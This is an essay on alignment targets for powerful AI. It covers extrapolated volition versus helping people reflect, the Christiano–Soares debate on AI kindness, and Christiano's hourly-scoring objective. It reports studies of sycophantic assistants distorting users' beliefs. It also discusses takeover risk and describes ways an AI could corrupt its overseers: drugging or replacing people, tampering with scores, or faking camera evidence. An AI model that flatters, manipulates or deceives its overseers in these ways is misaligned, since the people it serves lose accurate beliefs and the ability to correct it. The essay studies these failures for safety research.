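# Empowering people to reflect and choose, instead of modelling their idealized preferences

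## Acting on what people would want, or helping them find out

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend or value. Even if that work succeeded, a very capable AI that aimed to help people on their own terms would face a further problem when those people had not settled what they want. The AI could work out what they would want under better conditions, such as full information or long reflection, and bring that about. Or it could offer process-based help, which means supplying information, time, resources or options and letting people choose their own ends.

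### Why not simply do what people ask

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early and influential essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he said but fail to help him. Among other options, the helper could open both boxes so that Fred can look, or hand him box B. Opening the boxes is process-based help, while handing him box B acts on what he would want if he knew where the diamond was. The choice hardly matters here because Fred gets the diamond either way.

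Experience with current AI assistants provides some evidence for the worry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with a model set either to affirm them or not to. Compared with the others, people who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The experiment recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show what they went on to do.

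Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted belief, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell well below average where the transcript showed, often through the user's expressions of regret, that the user had adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its words. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Approval stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they hadn't noticed. The ratings come from a self-selected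 group and cover whole conversations, so they can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

Together, the two studies make a fair case that a user's immediate approval is a poor guide to what helps. They offer much less guidance on what should replace it. Possible replacements include the user's later regret and the judgement of a better-informed user.

### Idealized preferences

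A person's idealized preferences are what they would want under specified better conditions. The idealization is the set of conditions and changes that leads from their present preferences to the idealized ones. The idealization in "what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was" is very small, since it adds only one fact.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, describes three ways to idealize what someone wants. The first is to add knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because your friend would want it if they saw what was there. The second is to add arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. The third is to add self-knowledge and some self-control.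 A man who campaigns against green shoes believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart, but he would change his mind if he could see how much of his motive was bitterness.

Idealizations also differ in how far they depart from a person's current views. Yudkowsky measures this distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Philosophers have separate objections to the idea of a fully informed self, but people routinely use short-distance idealizations when they ask what they would think if they were calmer or knew more.

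### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, had thought longer and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together.

The AI would start from a model of each person's mind and estimate how that person's opinions would develop. Yudkowsky describes the target as what one would see after giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and watching where their views stood after fifty years of growing up. The AI would then check how far to trust its estimate. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the outcome is and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. Last, the AI would compare the results across people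 and act where strong, clear wishes coincide. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where wishes diverge, the AI would leave options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however their preferences were idealized, would want not to be destroyed by a rogue AI, so the AI should prevent that, but it should not settle which pizza toppings people get, because they would go on disagreeing about them.

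Coherent extrapolated volition is less high-handed than a short description suggests. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with some other arrangement. He also guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it and would keep humanity's work for themselves. So the proposal could end in process-based help. Authority would still be ordered differently, because the AI would consult its prediction first and living people would choose only within whatever that prediction left to them.

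Arbital concedes that even phrases like "know more" look complicated and value-laden, and recommends the scheme only for an AI whose builders are extremely confident they can align it. Those phrases pose more than an engineering problem, as even a single person's decision shows.

### Ana's decision

Ana is 60. Her doctors offer her a treatment that would extend her life by centuries and also change her temperament. Suppose an AI can predict her perfectly. She would refuse the treatment if the AI gave her every relevant fact now, but the person she would become after fifty years of thought would accept it.

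Unlike Fred, Ana is not missing a fact that would settle the matter. If she were fully informed now, she would refuse, even knowing that she would accept after decades of thought. Both answers are her idealized preferences, and the instruction to do what Ana would want does not specify which one to follow.

The later Ana has weighed more arguments, and the refusal may rest on a fear that she would outgrow. But the informed Ana of today is recognizably the person who asked for help, and fifty years can change someone's character as well as correct her mistakes. To choose between them, an AI needs a rule about whether longer reflection or closeness to the actual person carries more authority. It can't derive that rule from its predictions about Ana, so the AI or its designer has to supply one.

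Yudkowsky's essay offers relevant advice but does not resolve the question. Between humans, he writes, a helper should go no further than the point where the other person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling for someone else's own good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. By that standard, a doctor should accept Ana's refusal. But he adds that a vastly more powerful helper needs different precautions. For an AI, he suggested that distant future selves should have a strong power to warn and only a weak power to recommend, though later in the essay he moved this rule out of the starting design and left it for people to adopt afterwards if they liked it. The rule seems to favour leaving Ana untreated, but she would then die within a few decades, and her later self might well warn against that. "Leave options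 open" runs into the same difficulty, because Ana ages while the AI waits.

### Giving Ana the means to decide

An AI giving process-based help would turn to Ana herself instead of judging between two predicted versions of her. It would give her facts, time, money and further options, and then act on what she decides. The reason, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people must discover their values for themselves, and an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions.

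These four kinds of supply do different work:

- Information means facts, forecasts and arguments. Ana could learn how the treatment altered other patients, what they say about it now, and what the strongest case on each side is.
- Time means a longer period in which to think before she must choose, including relief from other demands on her days.
- Resources are money and other things that serve many purposes, such as tools or expert staff. Ana could pay for a second opinion, or stop working for a year.
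- Options are courses of action that were closed to her before. Researchers might develop a version of the treatment that leaves temperament alone, or a trial dose whose effects she could reverse.

They overlap, since money often buys time. They can also depend on one another. For example, no amount of money will get Ana a reversible dose if nobody has invented one.

Giving Ana enough time is difficult, because fifty years of thought would take her to 110, an age very few people reach. The AI would have to extend her life, which is a large part of what she is deciding about. If she objects only to the change of temperament, she might accept another way of staying alive. If she does not want a much longer life at all, giving her time to reconsider her refusal already overrides it. But if the AI gives her no extra years, she will probably die before reaching the view she would have held after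 fifty years of thought.

### Actual and hypothetical reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on hypothetical reflection, which an AI predicts or simulates, while process-based help relies on actual reflection, which living people carry out.

Hypothetical reflection would help someone in Ana's position because the AI could work out this afternoon what she would conclude after fifty years, while she is still young enough for treatment. It could also simulate those fifty years many times to see how often she changes her mind. If Ana does the reflecting herself, she does it only once, and her conclusion might depend on what she happens to read and whom she spends time with. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that Fred would need years of study to design an AI, and that different possible future Freds would probably design different ones.

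One objection to acting on a prediction of what Ana would want is that the prediction can be wrong, and she can't check fifty years of reasoning that she hasn't done. Yudkowsky also raised a moral problem, which he left open, that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Forbidding such simulations could bias the predictions. Even an accurate prediction of Ana's decision is not a decision she has made. When she does the reflecting herself, she can consult her friends, change the question or stop, and the person who reaches the conclusion is the one who lives with it. Yudkowsky himself thought that an AI would harm people by arguing with them on behalf of their extrapolated wishes, and that people should invent their own philosophies.

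### Goal inference

Much technical work on helpful AI uses goal inference, which does neither of these things. It estimates a person's goal from their behaviour in order to help them achieve it. The usual mathematical setting is the assistance game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. Only the human knows their goal, which is encoded by a parameter θ. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it after every human action. If b(θ) is its belief before the human takes action *a* in state *s*, its new belief is proportional to b(θ) × P(*a* | *s*, θ), where P(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that someone with goal θ would take that action in that state. In the paper's example, the human is building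 one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks, and the robot has to infer which one.

The timing of a helper's guess about what someone wants matters a good deal. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that watches someone assemble two blocks of particular colours in a simulated grid world. A late guess leaves little to help with, while an early but wrong guess makes the helper work towards the wrong goal and lose a lot of time.

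All of this assumes that the person already has a goal for the robot to find. Watching Ana at 60 might show that she dislikes change, but it can't show her settled view about the treatment, because she hasn't formed one yet. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites arguments that human goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them, so it bases its objective on the many goals a person might have. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also trains an assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to help people reach states where they have many choices. In programming, that means it writes the predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the human.

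### Why the strength of the helper matters

Friends and doctors face Ana's problem too, and they manage without a theory of idealization. They can't predict what she will think in fifty years, and she can ignore them or go to someone else. But a system far more powerful than any person or government might be able to predict both Anas, build the treatment, and stop anyone, including Ana, from interfering with its choice.

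The question would arise even if such a system cared about people only a little. If it had enormous wealth and spent a tiny fraction of it on human wishes, that fraction could still pay for everything Ana might ask for. Cost would no longer determine what the AI did, so it would have to decide whether caring for people on their own terms means granting the requests they make today, acting on one of their many possible idealizations, or giving them the means to go on thinking. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares disagree about how likely an AI that cared a little would be to get this right.

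## The dispute over whether an AI could simply let people decide

Christiano and Soares debated this in the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), a LessWrong forum post by Soares. The post is about a very broad kind of goodwill. People want ice cream for themselves, but many also want everyone else to have ice cream they enjoy, and would be glad if alien minds got whatever alien things they wanted. Soares shares that wish but thinks it is a human value like any other. He argues that an AI won't acquire it just by being intelligent, so its builders have to find a way to instill it.

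Christiano accepted this much, but he objected to what he saw as an underlying idea in the post, that an AI that took power would almost certainly care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. The argument soon turned to what it would mean for an AI to care slightly about people, and whether that would do them any good.

### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano defines kindness as caring about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they actually want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this. He thinks humans would spend more than one part in a million. People kill cows when it serves some other goal, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

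Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below one part in a trillion, and he found that confidence strange. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, have many different preferences, and some of them are kind. An AI with similarly messy preferences would have many chances to end up with a kind one, and acting on such a small amount of kindness would take so few of its resources that competition would hardly select against it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind. Christiano did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. If developers trained a system for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious handicap, it would stop being kind.

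Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources could be enough to give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future, if the AI spent it on satisfying their preferences "in precisely the right way". He had doubts about that condition.

### How satisfying people's preferences can go wrong

Soares gave several reasons why an AI that cared a little about people's preferences might still leave them badly off.

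An AI trying to satisfy people's preferences could act on what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests, what they want before they have thought much about it, or their extrapolated volition. Soares accepts that a capable AI could work out the last of these, but doubts that it would choose it, because it is a narrow target among many. He asks what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow older. Unlike Ana, who can say what she thinks about changing, a baby has no opinion about growing up. An AI that attended only to the baby's present wants could keep it fed and warm but never let it grow past the age of one. If the AI lets it grow up, it will become an adult with quite different wants, and what that adult is like will depend partly on the upbringing the AI provides.

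An AI might instead grant wishes exactly as people make them. Soares suspects that only the most careful and conscientious people would then end up alive and well. Fred risks only a diamond by choosing the wrong box, but someone who asks for a redesigned brain might lose the ability to notice that the request was a mistake.

People's preferences also aren't very consistent, and Soares thinks people could endorse every step in a long series of changes and end up somewhere their extrapolated volition would have rejected at the outset. Suppose Ana agrees to a small change that makes her calmer. The calmer Ana agrees to another, and after agreeing to thirty such changes, she no longer cares about anyone she used to love. She would have refused if someone had described the end result at the start, but an AI that asked only about the next step would never have heard an objection.

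Soares also argues that it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom, even while fulfilling their preferences. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they could. Most can't, so they get to grow out of them. Soares thinks humans trying to help a very alien species would struggle to supply power and wisdom in the right way, at least without some extrapolation of what the aliens would want.

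Finally, helpers are tempted to interfere. Soares imagines humans meeting a young alien species, and guesses they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it to mature. He might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same money could set them on a path to learning about friendship. Kindness taking few resources doesn't solve this problem, because the helper would rather use those resources for something else. If Soares is right about people, this also weakens Christiano's main piece of evidence, since humans would no longer be an example of a species that simply wants weaker creatures to get what they want.

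An AI that sincerely left every choice to people could avoid that last temptation, but it would still face careless wishes, gradual drift and power that comes too early. These are therefore the more serious difficulties for process-based help.

### Asking people whether they want the help

Christiano answered that an ordinary person who tries to help some creatures and finds that they hate it will try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, help people in a way that most of those people considered as bad as being murdered. But he thought utilitarians were unusual in this, and that most people would consult the beneficiaries first. He added that people who try to give others what they want often also care about letting them run their own lives, so a helper could avoid killing everyone without working out anyone's extrapolated volition.

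Christiano asked Soares to picture a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. The species can communicate clearly, its preferences are about as coherent as ours, and humans have no reason to kill it. One member hopes that humans will let the species get on with its life using a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live, and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano argued that the second member has a strange picture of what caring about others is like.

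Consultation is a good answer to the worry about fish and friendship, at least for creatures that can talk, because they can turn the lesson down. It helps much less with drift, where people agree every time the helper asks. Soares replied that he was picturing creatures that liked each proposal and still ended up somewhere bad, with nobody checking against their extrapolated volition. Christiano responded that he was asking whether a kind helper would bring about something its beneficiaries considered as bad as death, and was not talking about extrapolating volition in general.

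So Christiano and Soares were partly applying different standards. If humanity were consulted at every stage and still became placid and incurious over several centuries, Christiano's argument would succeed as long as people never regarded any of this as terrible. Soares would object that they might have lost most of what they would have cared about on reflection. Asking people first makes Christiano's lower standard look quite achievable for an AI that listens to the answers, but it isn't enough to meet Soares's higher one.

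It is also unclear whether an AI would ask people what they want. In a later LessWrong discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, one contributor argued that people had to learn to care for each other well, and that they did so because those who received clumsy care pushed back over many generations and had enough power to make their carers listen. The contributor suggested that a medieval person with superintelligent powers would probably make their loved ones miserable. Users and developers do push back against AI systems today, so part of this process exists, but people could lose the power to make an AI listen before it had learned enough from their complaints.

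### Leaving people alone

Another participant under Soares's post suggested a simpler approach. Someone worried about ruining aliens by helping them could avoid giving them any power or wisdom, which at worst would leave them as they were. The participant added that someone who cares about the aliens' preferences can also care about how the aliens themselves reflect on those preferences.

Leaving people alone works less well for an AI that already controls the energy supply, the factories and the armies than for a helper from far away. Humans who discovered life on another planet could turn their ship around, and the aliens would carry on because they had never depended on humans. But if an AI with that much control ignored people and pursued its own projects at full speed, its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. One participant in the thread estimated very roughly that sparing the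 Earth would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought that was about right. A month's delay matters little to an AI that is willing to wait, but the AI would still have to hold back on purpose to leave people alone.

It would also have to decide how much to leave them, which could be the whole Earth and all the sunlight that reaches it, or much less. It would need a policy for an approaching asteroid, a war, and a group of people trying to build a rival AI. If it had already invented a cure for cancer, it would have to either share the cure or let people die whom it could have saved. A baby left alone would die within days, and leaving Ana alone would mean never offering her the treatment.

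Vladimir Nesov, who also took part, described the strictest version of the idea. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed computation, give it some computing power, and let it run indefinitely. He called this only a "zeroth approximation" of kindness. Contact with the outside exposes people to influence, but an isolated world can also destroy itself, and he pointed out that humanity's present danger from AI arose on Earth. He thought the real task was to work out which outside influences a person or a society can receive without being corrupted. He considered the language of preferences and optimization a poor fit for this, because it encourages a helper to intervene wherever it could do some good. He wanted a way to describe offering people acceptable options without manipulating them.

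That is close to process-based help, and it brings back the problem that leaving people alone was meant to avoid. Leaving people alone still has some value, because a helper that does little will at least not give a teenager the means to make a bad philosophy permanent. But an AI that controls everything around people has no neutral option, and doing little is also a policy it would have to choose and defend.

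### Niceness and boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of the attitude Christiano had in mind. He describes niceness as responding directly to the preferences of those one deals with. If some aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, although other reasons could outweigh it. Carlsmith doesn't think that other people's preferences are all that matters. He argues that such a view runs into problems with sadists, merely possible people, and beings like Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.

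Much of the essay is about boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat everyone kindly, and spend all their spare money on paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, just as they leave alone stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish about what others do within their own domain. He thinks someone who woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip makers, where nobody suffered, should mostly leave them alone, even if he liked fun far more than paperclips. Niceness also includes actively helping others on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice.

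This is a plausible answer to Soares's worry about interfering helpers. A nice agent might well wish that the fish understood friendship, but it would recognize the wish as meddling and hold back. Carlsmith admits, though, that boundaries are hard to draw. Parents have no right to abuse their children at home, and he accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop atrocities. It is often unclear when something becomes someone's own, and he asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. The difficulty is worse with an AI that controls everything, because people's domain would extend as far as the AI decided it should.

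Boundaries also resolve conflicts between people better than conflicts within one life. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, suggests that the universe has such abundant resources that people who disagree can often live different sorts of lives. That could work for the paperclip makers and their neighbours, but Ana can't divide her life that way. If she takes the treatment, it changes the temperament of the woman who would have refused it, and if she doesn't, she never becomes the woman who would have been grateful for it.

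Carlsmith sets aside whether AIs will be nice, and he doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would arrive at this ethic. His essay supports Christiano's view of what respect for others involves, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would have such respect.

### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, raised a different problem in a comment on Soares's post. Even if an AI starts out with something like human kindness, it will rethink its concepts as it becomes far more intelligent, and Habryka doesn't expect its concept of kindness to hold up. Caring about the preferences of existing weak agents depends on what counts as a preference, as an agent, and even as existing, and he suspects all of these ideas are confused.

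Habryka compared the situation to someone from a pre-modern society learning that people in the future do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those people do nothing because they no longer believe there are gods to help, not because they have become callous. Similarly, he said he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and after enough thought his kindness towards rats might attach to an idealized rat that isn't much like a real one. He thought it more likely than not that he would eventually stop giving special weight to whoever happened to be alive in 2022. An AI might likewise end up being kind to an ideal of humanity that no living person resembles.

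Christiano replied that this amounted to a prediction about what humans would do after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, want to kill others who wished to go on living. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and steer its own development away from it. Habryka answered that the result needn't horrify the AI. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and who evidently weren't horrified by reasoning that horrifies him.

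Someone else gave a more practical answer, using fish as an example. You might be unsure whether being kind to fish means giving them pleasure, keeping them in a natural habitat, or intruding on them as little as possible. You can probably still find an option that is better than killing them on all three counts. So an AI could be uncertain about what kindness means and still avoid the worst outcomes.

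This reply is strong where the different readings agree. Under all of them, an AI should not kill Ana, but they conflict over her treatment. The reply also assumes that each reading is about the fish now alive, which is part of what Habryka doubted. The contributor who wrote about clumsy care extended his doubt to people. "A human's values" could mean anything from someone's momentary urges to the result of long reflection. An AI that settled on momentary urges might freeze everyone in an instant of bliss and consider that kind.

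### What the two conceded

During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He wrote that such goals might fairly commonly lead an AI to care about existing agents in some form, and he put the support for this at 1 in 1,000 or better. That is still far below Christiano's expectations, and Soares did not say what his final view would be.

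Christiano was arguing only against the idea that an AI would be indifferent to people. He never claimed that losing control to one would be safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a grave and irreversible mistake even if nobody died. When a participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part pleasure in exercising power over others, he agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted.

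The participants did not settle how natural the human way of caring is. Soares could imagine an AI that happened to grant wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that one would happen to do right by people in the way humans find intuitively reasonable. One participant replied that kindness isn't an arbitrary target like a taste for ice cream, since any species that builds an AI has reason to wonder whether it will be kind. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility of a kind AI, but it doesn't favour one form of kindness over another. Both sides were also reasoning from a single example, since humans are the only species whose kindness anyone has observed.

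The form that process-based help takes matters a great deal. One outcome Soares came to take more seriously was an AI that confines people within limits and, inside those limits, gives them power before they have the wisdom to use it. Such an AI would let people decide, but they could still ruin themselves.

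## Protecting people while they deliberate

Christiano has proposed a policy under which an AI would hold power on people's behalf until they knew what to do with it. The policy has three parts:

- Keep people safe, and let them deliberate and mature however they want.
- Maximize option value in the meantime. Option value is the value of keeping possibilities open until one knows which to take.
- When people have worked out what they want, listen to them and do it.

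In Ana's case, the AI would protect her while she thinks, build up the money and medical knowledge that either decision might require, and act on her answer whenever she reaches one. It would need to know what keeps a person safe and which kinds of power are useful for many different ends, but it would not have to predict her answer. That is far less knowledge than coherent extrapolated volition requires.

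### Gaining influence before deciding how to use it

The policy relies on an idea that *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) introduces with a simple case. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The AI already has a goal, perhaps making paperclips, and can start pursuing it at once. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, which looks like a serious handicap.

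The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence whose use they can decide later. If the unaligned AI grows rich by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money in its owners' account. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued from symmetry that if the humans formed 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence.

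Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful default, but not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn how to build aligned AI at all. Others arise because an aligned AI has to look after people. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague. And if an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an enemy gains as much by changing what he wants as by killing him. Paul could refuse to talk to anyone except under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that people would accept that. People also want things other than influence. If they invested only a tenth of their resources in the long-run future while an unaligned AI invested everything, the unaligned AI could end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

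In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who each want time to think. They could agree to pause their rivalry, but they would have to halt all fighting and every economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Instead, they could let their AI systems earn money, fight wars and keep them safe. Christiano hopes that, if the systems protect them well enough, their conclusions will depend very little on the competition around them. Persuasion is harder to deal with, because Alice needs to talk to other people in order to think well, and those conversations give Bob's side a chance to manipulate her. Christiano expected this part to be messy and had no clean answer to it.

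Maximizing option value may also be harder than it sounds. Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Christiano on LessWrong for years, compares it to a large multiplication table. Someone who understands multiplication can easily extend the table, but someone who has only memorized it can't. Similarly, it is easy to say which resources are worth having if you know what they are for, but an AI that doesn't know people's final goals might keep hoarding dollars after they became worthless. The usual reply is that keeping options open is a good idea whenever you are unsure what someone wants. That seems right for health and safety, but it is less convincing for new technologies, where an AI might have to choose between two kinds of power without knowing what anyone would use them for.

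### From imagined people to real ones

A policy isn't yet an objective that an AI could pursue. Christiano's first attempt to write down such an objective was *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano's version places a computer emulation of a particular person's mind in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power. The AI then adopts whatever values the emulation eventually settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely stated goal that did not obviously lead to terrible results.

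This is hypothetical reflection, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. When Christiano returned to the problem, he kept much of the structure, but the people deliberating are now real and live in the world that the AI is protecting. They deliberate for as long as they like, review everything the AI saw and did, and then score its behaviour from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing of moral importance happened. The AI tries to earn a high score.

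He had two reasons for the change. First, an AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, whereas any AI that seeks power has to make predictions about the real world. Second, imaginary humans in circumstances no one has experienced might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

Using real people has a serious drawback, which Christiano himself pointed out. An AI can easily interfere with people who rely on it for protection and supplies, whereas it can't interfere with a deliberation that its designers have defined as sealed off from it. If its objective simply defines value as whatever people conclude, the AI could get a perfect score by corrupting the deliberation it was supposed to protect, so that people conclude it has done a perfect job. Drugging them, indoctrinating them or replacing them with obedient copies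 might well be easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy.

Christiano wanted to avoid the obvious fix of defining value as what people would have concluded if nobody had interfered with them, because it would bring back hypothetical deliberation and many of its problems.

### Scoring every hour

His own fix relies on people having fairly dependable preferences about the next hour, even if they have no idea what should happen in the next thousand years. They don't want to trip and break their necks, and if they ask for a hamburger, they want a hamburger. They may not know whether they will be safe by evening or whether a company their AI runs is making money, but they can object if something terrible happened to them earlier that day.

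The objective combines these short-term judgements with a final one:

1. For each short period, such as an hour, the person considers who they actually became by the end of it. They estimate how much of what they value was lost by replacing their earlier self with that person, from 0% (nothing) to 100% (everything).
2. Eventually the person becomes wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, and more. They then score the outcome from 0%, for a barren universe, to 100%, for a universe that people have used in the best possible way. Christiano leaves out negative outcomes for simplicity.
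3. The AI's utility is the product of the share that survived each period and the final score.

If ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ are the losses in each of *n* periods and *F* is the final score, the utility is

*U* = (1 − ℓ₁) × (1 − ℓ₂) × … × (1 − ℓₙ) × *F*.

The AI multiplies its hourly scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero, however high the other scores are. If it averaged them instead, it could spend one of the about 87,600 hours in ten years killing Ana and replacing her with a robot accomplice. The zero for that hour would lower the average by about 0.001%, and the accomplice would award full marks from then on.

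Christiano expected most hourly losses to be exceptionally small but gave no figures, so the numbers in this table are only illustrative. They show how much of the product remains before the final score.

| Loss in each hour | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 92% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 92% | 65% |
| 0.001%, plus one hour of total corruption | 0% | 0% | 0% |

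The product rule works well for ruling out a single catastrophe, but over long periods its result depends on differences too small for anyone to notice. Ana could not tell whether she had lost 0.001% or 0.0001% of what she values in the past hour. Over fifty years of thought, that difference in each hour would determine whether the AI counted her deliberation as mostly intact or almost worthless. An hour in which she learned something important also can't make up for earlier losses, because the best score an hour can get is that she lost nothing.

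The rule could also lead the AI to rush Ana's deliberation. At the higher rate of loss, another year of thought removes about 8% of the product, so it is worthwhile only if it improves her final score by at least 9%. The AI could also discourage her from changing at all. The final score gives some protection against this, because Ana has to become wise before she can give one, but the two parts of the objective conflict.

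Multiplication helps with the gradual drift that Soares described. Suppose Ana thinks that each of thirty small changes costs her 5% of what she values. She might accept each one for some benefit, but the product would fall to 21%, so the AI would have a strong reason not to lead her through them all. Multiplication doesn't help if she considers each change an improvement, because every loss would then be zero and the product would stay at 100%.

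Christiano thought there were probably many problems with combining the scores in this way, but he considered the direction promising.

### Judges who can see what the AI sees

One commenter on the proposal asked why the AI wouldn't tamper with the hourly scores. It might make small hidden changes that built up until the final judge would approve of anything. Christiano answered that tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement should earn an hourly score close to zero, since a person altered that much no longer tracks what they used to value.

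Someone still has to give the right score. Christiano accepted that the hourly judges would need to understand whatever the AI understood about the situation, including any subtle effect that the air or the news was having on people. He called this the meat of the safety problem and spent almost all his time on it. In his view, the advantage of the scheme is that the judges only have to recognize tampering, and don't also have to settle what people ultimately want. This assumes that they can recognize tampering without a theory of what is valuable.

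*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to give judges that understanding. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to humans. Swapping the diamond for a fake produces the same footage as stopping a thief. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the swap, so the researchers want to train it to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. But humans have to mark the training answers, and an AI that reports what a human would believe after watching the footage gets the same marks as an honest one, as long as the training cases are simple enough for humans to get right. Each training method that the paper examines in detail fails in at least one imaginable case.

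An appendix explains how honest answers to fairly simple questions could guide a very powerful AI. A person looks at the futures the AI might bring about and picks the near-future person they would most trust to make the next decision. They will usually pick themselves a day later, fed and unharmed. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone far along the chain is wise enough to judge what the AI should do today.

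If each step were a year, people in 2028 would judge whether 2029 was going well, and people in 2029 would judge 2030. People in 2028 would only have to decide whether the people of 2029 were fit to judge the technology, customs and ideas of 2030, without having to understand these themselves. The AI has to predict these judgements because it must act before anyone has made them. But Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict the opinions of people in the distant future in detail. It only has to predict that people would be unhappy with a future in which they were dead or powerless.

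Small errors could build up along the chain. The report argues that ordinary life carries the same risk, since everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow and then trusts that person to carry on. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a guarantee, because people have never had one. But the comparison is weaker for life alongside a powerful AI, because ordinary life doesn't usually include an opponent that can search thousands of possible influences for the one that works.

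In the report's example of such an opponent, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You are healthy and happy, and nobody who looked at any single year would see anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with others in which you watched different advertisements that seemed equally harmless beforehand. If nearly every other version of you finds the paperclip plan absurd, the AI should distrust the version who likes it.

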